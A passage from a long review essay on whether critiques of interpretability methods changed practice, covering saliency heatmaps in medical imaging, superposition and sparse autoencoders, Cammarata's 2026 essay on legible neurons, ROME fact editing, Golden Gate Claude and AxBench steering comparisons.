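Citing a critique did not seem to make researchers more likely to act on it. Eleven of the 253 papers cited Miller and colleagues, who complained in 2017 that researchers were not testing explanations on people. Six of the eleven included a human study, about the same rate as among the other papers, though eleven papers are too few to rule out a modest effect.

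### Heatmaps compared with radiologists' outlines

Medical imaging is a good place to look for the effects of the critiques because radiologists can mark where a disease appears. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight heatmap methods on two public collections of chest X-rays, one with outlines of collapsed lungs and the other with boxes around signs of pneumonia.

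They treated each pixel's score as a guess about whether the pixel belonged to the diseased area. They then measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a map covers the diseased area without highlighting healthy tissue. A perfect map scores 1. For comparison, they averaged the marked areas from other patients into a single map and used it for every patient. This map shows where the disease usually appears but uses no information from the X-ray being tested.

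| Source of the map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average map from other patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients but scores whole regions instead of single pixels, beat the average map on either collection. It was the best method at finding disease, but it failed the researchers' randomization test on both collections, so its maps did not clearly depend on what the network had learned.

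Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and the researchers treated these outlines as correct. A separate group of radiologists did the same task, which showed how closely specialists agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its highest-scoring pixel fell inside the correct outline 29.4% less often, on average, than the point chosen by the second group. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 65.9%. Compared with the radiologists, Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small, irregular in shape or present in several places.

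Grad-CAM did do better on consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung. Its maps overlapped with the correct outlines 56.1% more than the second group's did. But its maps could be poor even when the network classified well. The network scored 0.969 at detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel landed on the device only 36% of the time.

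Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the network or the heatmap method was at fault. Arun and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network may learn to recognize the tube, and a faithful map would then score badly because it would highlight the tube, much of which may lie outside the outlined area. The two studies therefore provide little evidence about faithfulness, but strong evidence against using a heatmap to find disease, which Arun and colleagues say clinical researchers were doing.

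### What medical researchers still use

The warning reached a medical audience in October 2022, when a journal published Saporta and colleagues' results and Harvard Medical School reported them in *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. But researchers continued to publish heatmaps. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies from 2017 to 2024, more than half of them from 2024. In 305 of the studies, researchers explained a finished model with a separate method, and the most common type of method was visual.

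Of the 371 studies, 48% reported no validation of their explanations. Among the 193 that did, 104 relied on experts or users and only 10 on quantitative measures alone. The review selected studies that focused on explanation, so researchers who add a heatmap as an afterthought may check it even less often.

Mammography shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, found 14 studies up to January 2026 that met their criteria. Five judged explanations only by whether they looked plausible, and none tested whether explanations helped radiologists. In one study, Grad-CAM's highest-scoring point fell within the marked lesion 41% of the time. Six studies used models designed to be interpretable from the start, compared with five that applied heatmaps or similar methods to a finished model, which suggests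 some change in practice.

Many medical AI papers use no explanation method. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found one in only 40 of 213 studies. When researchers do use one, they often choose Grad-CAM. Of the 127 studies in *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, 47 used an explanation method and 31 used Grad-CAM. *Capsule Neural Networks with Bayesian Optimization for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection* calls Grad-CAM "the de facto standard for medical images".

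Grad-CAM's popularity does not mean that medical researchers ignored the critiques, since it had done better than Guided Backpropagation in the original randomization tests. Some repeat those critiques. *Segmentation-Free 3D Deep Learning for CT-Based Chronic Rhinosinusitis Classification* warns that heatmaps can miss the relevant anatomy and vary between networks trained on the same task, and calls for quantitative checks. *StoneXAI-Net*, a paper on kidney stones, says that in its field "the explanation is demonstrated rather than assessed".

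Heatmaps sometimes do well in tests. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the images a second time, since everyone read them without heatmaps first. But the maps' highest-scoring points matched the radiologists' markings 91% of the time, far more often than in the mammography study. A method's results on one medical task therefore seem to be a poor guide to its results on another.

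### Software, checklists and regulators

The Quantus toolkit now makes it easier to test an explanation, with measures of faithfulness and robustness as well as randomization tests. However, users have to seek it out, while explanation methods come ready to run in packages such as Captum. A method's inclusion in a package does not mean it has passed randomization tests. Captum, first released in 2019, includes Guided Backpropagation, which failed the original tests in 2018. Readers can rarely rerun the explanations in a published study, since only 65 of the 371 cancer-imaging studies shared their code.

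Radiologists have a reporting checklist for AI studies, called CLAIM. Under the 2020 version, authors should describe any explanation methods, such as saliency maps, and how they validated them. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) updated the checklist. The validation request matches what the critics wanted, but it covers only reporting and sets no standard for how well a heatmap must perform. The number of later studies without validation also suggests that many authors did not follow it.

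Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, have begun to study the problem. Their paper, *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), proposes testing whether an explanation stays consistent after small changes to the image, matches what experts expect, reflects how the model works, and helps the user. They tried the first three tests on two relatives of Grad-CAM, using 150 artificial mammograms. When they varied the X-ray dose or rotated the image, the heatmaps changed noticeably even though the model's accuracy stayed stable.

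This responds directly to the lack of evaluation and keeps plausibility separate from faithfulness. But Lago and colleagues published it as research, so it does not require manufacturers to run the tests.

European law is binding but much less specific. The EU's AI Act treats AI systems for cancer diagnosis as high-risk and requires them to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It does not prescribe heatmaps, SHAP or any other explanation method, and it sets no test of faithfulness. A company could try to meet such a general duty with an attractive heatmap, and Fotopoulos and colleagues worry that explanations could become a "checkbox" feature. An amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

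### Why the response was uneven

Arun and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants to locate disease train a network to do so instead of using a heatmap. Such a network needs training images on which someone has marked the disease, and Saporta and colleagues note that these markings are slow and costly to produce. Heatmaps are attractive because they don't require these markings. A network trained to locate disease also doesn't explain why a separate classifier reached its diagnosis, so researchers who want that explanation still need another tool. They would struggle to choose one based on evidence, because many of the measures for comparing heatmaps are unreliable.

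Critics also gave conflicting advice. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues found that the plain gradient passed their tests and Guided Backpropagation failed. Arun and colleagues, who included Adebayo, found that Guided Backpropagation passed on both X-ray collections and the plain gradient failed on one of them. The two studies set different standards. Arun and colleagues passed a method if randomizing the network changed its map at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray did. This test is harder for speckled maps because they already differ greatly between patients.

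Many users work in fields with other priorities. Chaszczewicz cites a survey in which clinicians described explanations as a way to justify their decisions. Arun and colleagues mention a study in which eye specialists rated Guided Backpropagation highly. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that people outside the field often lack the expertise to use methods that require a deep understanding of a model's internals. This may help explain why outsiders prefer simple tools such as Grad-CAM.

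A heatmap also takes little work to add. Grad-CAM works on an existing image classifier without changes to its design, and Pesapane and colleagues say that researchers often choose it for this reason. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a study of tuberculosis screening, examined a small selection of heatmaps without any marked disease to compare them with, and described this step as exploratory. Checking the maps properly would have required radiologists to mark the X-rays, which is much more work than producing the maps.

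Journals and conferences do little to change this balance. Orgad and colleagues complain in a position paper that interpretability researchers can publish a new method without demonstrating a use for it, and that reviewers may dismiss practical demonstrations as "merely engineering". They don't measure how often this happens, but their complaint fits Nauta and colleagues' finding that a third of method papers at major conferences offered only anecdotal evidence.

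### Refuted methods and outdated ones

A method may fall out of use because researchers stopped using the models it explained, rather than because of its critics. Jain and Wallace, for example, tested attention mainly in BiLSTMs, which transformers have since replaced in most language research. A decline in BiLSTM heatmaps would therefore be weak evidence that the critique had an effect.

Researchers can also test an old explanation method while switching to a new model. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* compares a transformer with an older convolutional network, the type of image classifier Grad-CAM was designed for. A radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps from the older network without knowing which model had produced them. Only 37 highlighted the correct slice of the scan, and none accurately marked the core of the lesion. The researchers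 preferred the transformer's attention maps. They had evidence against the Grad-CAM maps, but they were also proposing the transformer as a new model.

The effect of criticism is easier to see where the models stayed the same, as in cancer imaging. Convolutional networks were still the largest group of deep learning models in Fotopoulos and colleagues' review, at 149 of 260 studies. Visual explanations were still the most common type there, years after the randomization tests and the chest X-ray comparisons, so the critiques did not end the use of heatmaps in the field.

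Guided Backpropagation is a better candidate for a method that lost users because of criticism. It failed the best-known test, and the reviews of brain tumour and oral cancer studies list Grad-CAM among the common methods but do not mention Guided Backpropagation. However, neither review shows how popular Guided Backpropagation was in those fields before 2018, and researchers may have preferred Grad-CAM because its soft blobs are easier to read. Counting how many studies that used convolutional networks applied each method each year could show whether Guided Backpropagation declined after the test.

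## A neuron for cats and cars, and the turn to sparse autoencoders

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability hoped to read a network's calculation directly from its neurons and the weights that connect them. They soon found a neuron that responded to both cats and cars. That neuron and a circuit from the same network helped convince much of the field that neurons were too tangled to study directly and that researchers needed sparse autoencoders to separate them. In October 2026, one of the people who had published both examples wrote that the field had misread them.

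### The neuron and the circuit

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* introduced it in 2020 as an exception, since most neurons that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues had examined seemed to detect one thing that a person could name. They ruled out the possibility that it was detecting something cats and cars have in common, because images optimized to activate it contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature".

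They cited only feature visualization for the cat-and-car neuron. They had more evidence for curve detectors, which they had also tested with artificial curves and rebuilt by hand. An optimized image can show what excites a neuron, but a person still has to judge by eye whether the parts of the image have anything in common.

Mixed neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron in the next layer has a large positive weight from 4e:55, a researcher cannot tell whether the later neuron uses the information about cats or about cars.

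The circuit seemed to explain why such neurons exist. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars from windows above wheels. Olah and colleagues expected to find another car neuron in the next layer, but the car signal fed into several neurons that mainly detected dogs. They suggested that this arrangement, which they called superposition, saved space by letting the network store "car" without using up a neuron on it. Dogs and cars rarely appear in the same part of a photograph, so later layers could work out which was present from the pattern across several neurons.

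The circuit therefore supported the argument more strongly than the neuron did. A neuron that mixes cats and cars might simply be the result of poor training. But the network first builds a clean car detector and then spreads its signal among dog neurons, which suggests that the mixing is useful.

### Three features in two dimensions

As a small example of superposition, two neurons can represent three features. The neurons' two activations mark a point on a plane, and each feature has a direction on that plane, 120 degrees from the others: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). The neurons store the sum of the directions for whichever features are present. To read a feature back, we multiply each coordinate of the stored point by the matching coordinate of that feature's direction, add the results and replace any negative total with zero.

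| Features present | Stored point | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme recovers a feature perfectly when it appears alone. When two appear together, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel out. The scheme therefore works only if the features are rare. If each feature appears independently on 1% of inputs, two or more appear together on about 0.03% of inputs. That rises to half of all inputs if each feature appears half the time.

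Both neurons in this example are polysemantic. The first has an activation of 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C, and the second has 0.87 for B and −0.87 for C. Anyone who studied the neurons one by one would see the features mixed together, although the network keeps all three distinct.

In a larger network with a 4,096-dimensional space, two random directions typically overlap by only about 1/√4096, or 1/64, compared with 1/2 in the example. The network could therefore represent far more than 4,096 features with little interference between any two of them.

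In 2022, researchers at Anthropic showed that training can lead a network to store more features than it has dimensions. They trained toy networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were common, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks stored four of them, and then all five, arranged as a pentagon.

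These experiments show that superposition is possible and that ordinary training can produce it. But the researchers had made the features themselves and knew how many there were, so the results do not establish that InceptionV1 or a language model uses superposition. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) note in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that most studies of superposition have used idealized features, which are rare and unrelated to one another. Real features, such as wheels and windows, often occur together.

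### What a sparse autoencoder optimizes

If a network does overlap its features, a researcher has to find their directions before studying them. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this. It takes a list of activations x, calculates a much longer list of feature strengths f, and uses f to rebuild x:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to minimize

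‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, and λ sets how much it counts. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could describe the same point in many equally good ways. In the example above, the three directions add up to zero, so the point (1, 0) equals both A and 1.5 A + 0.5 B + 0.5 C. Both descriptions rebuild the point exactly, but with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so training favours the simpler one.

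The penalty also distorts the result a little. For (1, 0), the sum of error and penalty is lowest at 0.95 A, because shrinking the feature to that point lowers the penalty more than it raises the error. The autoencoder therefore only approximates the network.

In 2023, the case for using autoencoders on language models looked strong because few individual neurons seemed interpretable. Cammarata recalls that when Anthropic's researchers studied a small one-layer model that year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

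But clear features from an autoencoder are not evidence that the network was in superposition. The autoencoder is trained to find short descriptions of the activations, whether or not the network uses the features in them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists sparse autoencoders among the methods that can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics produced apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Later studies separately tested whether the features are useful in practice.

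### How a tentative idea became common knowledge

Olah and colleagues were cautious about superposition. They called their three main claims about features and circuits speculative, and wrote that networks "presumably" spread features across neurons to save space. This caution faded as the idea became better known. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) credited Cammarata in its headline with helping to prove that AI was "a Tangled Black Box".

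Popular accounts often conveyed the conclusion through a striking image. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a blog post about Anthropic's 2023 autoencoder paper, has a section called "Inside Every AI Is A Bigger AI, Trying To Get Out". The heading is a memorable summary of superposition, but it presents a hypothesis as fact. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with Goodfire's founder, defined superposition as "single neurons that code multiple concepts" and said that the company had disentangled it.

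That definition confuses an observation, that a neuron responds to several things, with superposition, which is only one possible explanation. A reader commenting on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests that the neuron may instead track a single concept the researcher does not recognize. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics might look at a part of a model that estimates entropy and see only a strange mixture of things.

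### Cammarata's second look

Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, presents the October 2026 essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" as a working hypothesis and withdraws the circuit as evidence. If the network had hidden the car signal among dog neurons, some later neuron should recover it from that combination, but Cammarata says none does, and attributes the pattern to ordinary generalization. Cammarata adds that the circuit was "the only one we showed, and the only one I ever saw", and knows of no other published example.

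The picture of a car signal flowing into dog neurons was accurate. Testing the separate claim that later layers could unpack that signal would have required tracing the weights one step further.

Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. "Zoom In" had ruled out this kind of shared feature. The new explanation would also have to account for the neuron's response to furry legs. Looking at more pictures is unlikely to settle the matter. A better test would be to show the network plain V shapes, and cats and cars edited to remove the V, and measure the neuron's response.

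Cammarata's strongest evidence about InceptionV1 comes from retraining it. The original model's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. When Cammarata changed the architecture but kept the model's size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, whereas superposition would predict neurons that respond to unrelated things.

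The muddle in the last layer disappeared even though the number of neurons stayed the same, which suggests that a lack of neurons did not cause it. This is weaker evidence about models with other architectures.

For language models, the essay reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. The audit counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who had not watched the neuron develop during training might have called those jobs unrelated.

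Auditors can also err in the other direction and see a single job where there is none, because people are good at finding links between almost any two things. Researchers could check for this by mixing examples from two randomly chosen neurons and counting how often the same auditors still find a single job.

### The companion paper

On 10 November, Goodfire published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such models divide many of their neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to a few experts.

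For every token, the researchers switched off the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activations. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons also had a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others, although the paper acknowledges that some are genuinely polysemantic.

The researchers then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways. A second model used them to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time. It also used them to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, and substituting these simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Finally, the descriptions were used to help write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

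These are evaluations, since a wrong description could fail all three. But telling a passage where the neuron fires from random text is fairly easy, and 95% accuracy means less for a neuron that seldom fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. The judge would raise more than 50 false alarms for each correct detection. The simulation is a harder test because it checks whether the description captures what the rest of the network needs from the neuron.

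### Sceptics and a test on 23 models

The essay drew extravagant praise and sharp criticism. One researcher called it a major moment in scientific history, and Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, presented it as arguing that people can precisely map how models "think". According to the Newsroom America summary, MIT Technology Review also spoke to sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture.

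Potts dismissed the essay before the companion paper appeared, and the paper's tests partly answer the charge that the essay was a hunch. They don't answer Hilton's objection, because a network's behaviour depends on how its neurons work together, and describing every neuron would not explain that. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

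In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the LessWrong group inneratom-ai (2026) tested whether the companion paper's result about weak neurons holds more widely, using 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group measured how many neurons each model needed per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%, rather than fixing the share of neurons to keep.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
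|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total grew 36-fold. Reading a description of every neuron the largest Gemma model needs for one token, at ten seconds each, would take about 33 days without a break.

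The 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept also looks less typical. They left a shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. When its neurons are counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons, although ranking all of them together reduces the share needed to 12%.

The study's title overstates its results. The study measured how many neurons a model needs, not whether people can understand them, so it neither confirms nor refutes the 90% figure. The group plans to test that figure next.

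### Persuasion by examples, again

Cammarata criticizes the field for building a theory on one misread circuit, but the essay also relies on memorable examples, such as the growth of "iy" into "do it yourself". Its headline percentages are also partly meant to persuade. Cammarata says a single score isn't very important, but early reviewers "felt unanchored" without one. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) is a mostly critical reply, but it praised the "well-designed graphics" in Goodfire's work. It also pointed out that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the techniques apply to models with unpublished architectures.

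Unlike the original demonstration, the essay lets readers browse the retrained InceptionV1 and pick neurons for themselves, which makes it harder for attractive examples to mislead them. The companion paper also compares neurons with random directions, a control that "Zoom In" did not include for the cat-and-car neuron.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells interpretability products for language models and the life sciences, and customers are more likely to buy them if they believe models are legible. OpenAI has discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But the essay undercuts the company's earlier claim to have disentangled superposition, and Cammarata had to disown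 a well-known result to write it. These interests don't justify dismissing the findings, but they are a reason to look for evidence from elsewhere.

Some of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which had published much of the best-known work on sparse autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and John the evangelist. The two seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

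But legible neurons are not always the best tool. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than keyword searches.

### The remaining evidence for superposition

Losing the car circuit does not refute superposition. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues still see "ample evidence" that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, although they say the field has lacked a principled account of why. The results from the toy networks also remain valid because they never depended on InceptionV1.

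Superposition may also occur in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or about 459,000 neurons, and they all write to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 directions can be perpendicular to one another in that stream, so the neurons' outputs have to overlap. This creates a strong reason to compress whatever the model stores, though it does not prove that the model stores 459,000 separate features.

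Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. One argument is that overlapping features everywhere would create too much noise. If 100 other features are active and each overlaps with a given feature by a random 1/64, their combined interference is typically about √100/64, or 0.16 of a feature's full strength. With 1,000 active features it would be about 0.49, enough to make an absent feature look half present. Neurons could reduce this interference by ignoring weak signals, but only if they weren't adding interference of their own.

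If Linsefors is right, Cammarata could be correct that most neurons are legible, and sparse autoencoders could still be useful for the residual stream. Testing this in a real model requires a way to count its features without assuming superposition. An autoencoder cannot provide that count, because the researcher decides how many features it can learn.

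## Edited facts and steered features as demonstrations

Researchers can find out whether a network relies on a neuron by changing something inside the network and observing how its output changes, whereas a picture of what excites the neuron cannot show this. Two demonstrations of such changes became well known. In 2022 researchers rewrote single facts stored in a language model, and in 2024 Anthropic released a chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Others then tested whether a successful change confirms the explanation behind it, and whether simpler methods work as well.

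### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where a language model stores a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, has three steps:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save every activation.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent the landmark's name and run the model again, so that it loses track of which landmark the sentence is about.
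3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) shows a trace of this sentence in which the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.501, that activation's effect would be 0.5. Repeating the restoration for every token and layer maps where information about the fact passes through the model.

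Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feedforward layers, the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feedforward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject at the last token of its name.

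They tested this idea with an editing method called ROME. It treats the weights W in one feedforward layer as a memory that turns a key, which identifies the subject, into a value, which holds facts about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, a program finds the key k for "Space Needle", searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris", and replaces W with

W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / [(C⁻¹k)ᵀk]

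The new weights turn k into v exactly. C describes how keys vary across Wikipedia text and helps protect other memories. In a simple case where C has no effect and k is (1, 0), a subject with the key (0, 1) keeps its old value. A subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of the change, so an edit can spill over to similar subjects.

Meng and colleagues measured this spillover by inserting 7,500 false facts, one at a time, and comparing the probabilities of the false and true answers.

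| | False answer more likely | Same, with the prompt reworded | True answer still more likely for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

One edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The model then wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in physics. The edit therefore changed much more than one memorized sentence. But the model stores "The Space Needle is in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

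### Editing where the fact is not

On average, the edits worked best in roughly the layers that tracing had picked out. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where the model stores facts. But averages can match even if tracing is wrong about individual facts, so Hase and colleagues checked 652 facts one by one in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best on facts with strong tracing effects at the edited layer. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

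These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all the combinations, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving 41.5% unexplained, but adding tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points.

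They suggest this is because "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Each layer adds to a running total, so an edit in one layer can override what others have contributed. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle feedforward layers could hold any fact. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can supply an answer but doesn't establish that the original answer came from that layer.

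Hase and colleagues think causal tracing reveals where a model carries information about a fact, but they object to using successful edits as proof of those locations. In many earlier studies, researchers had checked their claims about a network's parts in a similar way, by changing the suggested part and looking for the expected effect, without trying the same change elsewhere.

### One feature in a public chatbot

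Anthropic's researchers had used a sparse autoencoder to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. On 23 May 2024, the company let the public talk to a version of the model with that feature turned up, which stayed online for 24 hours (Anthropic, *Golden Gate Claude*, 2024).

The programmer and blogger Willison (2024) called Golden Gate Claude "absurdly fun and weird". In one answer he posted, the chatbot's first suggestion for a pet pelican's name was "Golden Gate". In another, it gave instructions for covering the bridge in chocolate. A week later, the Hard Fork podcast episode *Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability + Safety Vibe Check* (2024) billed the experiment as "a major breakthrough" in understanding language models.

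Turning up the feature changed the model's output in the way the feature's label predicted. A list of bridge-related texts could not have shown this, because a feature might become active near mentions of the bridge without affecting what the model writes. Visitors could also ask their own questions, so Anthropic could not have picked only the best answers.

Anthropic chose the Golden Gate Bridge feature from millions, and a famous landmark with a distinctive name may be much easier to isolate than deception or harmful intent. Anthropic also kept the feature strongly active whatever the question, so the chatbot's answers reveal little about what the feature does in ordinary use. The demonstration included no comparison with other methods, though instructing a chatbot to mention the bridge in every answer could produce similar behavior.

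### Steering 500 concepts instead of one

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for 500 concepts in *AxBench*. They took the concepts from the labels of features in Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind had released for its Gemma models, so an autoencoder had supposedly found each one.

To test steering, Wu and colleagues gave two Gemma models ordinary instructions and used each method to steer the answers toward a concept. Another language model graded every answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is 0 if any of them is 0. A fluent answer about the bridge that ignored the user's question would therefore score 0. For each concept, they tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that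 scored best on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

They also tested whether each method could detect the concept in a text. On this measure, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | Not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
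| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Difference in means is one of the simplest steering methods. It averages the activations on texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average on texts that do not, and adds the resulting direction to the model's activations. It beat the autoencoder at both detection and steering. Using labelled examples to choose the autoencoder's features made detection much better, but only about as good as counting words, which scored 0.914. It did not improve steering.

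The labels may be partly to blame. A program wrote them, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they often describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. In a follow-up, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and relabelled features with a supervised procedure. Their autoencoders came close to LoRA on the same benchmark, so the first result had understated what the features could do. However, prompting had comfortably beaten LoRA in the original comparison, and a supervised procedure gives up part of the autoencoder's advantage of learning without labelled examples.

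### Probes for headlines and harmful requests

Monitoring a model for dangerous requests requires detecting them, not steering the model. The standard tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. Probes can learn coincidental patterns when training examples are scarce or unreliable. A probe limited to a few meaningful features might avoid this, and two research teams tested whether it does.

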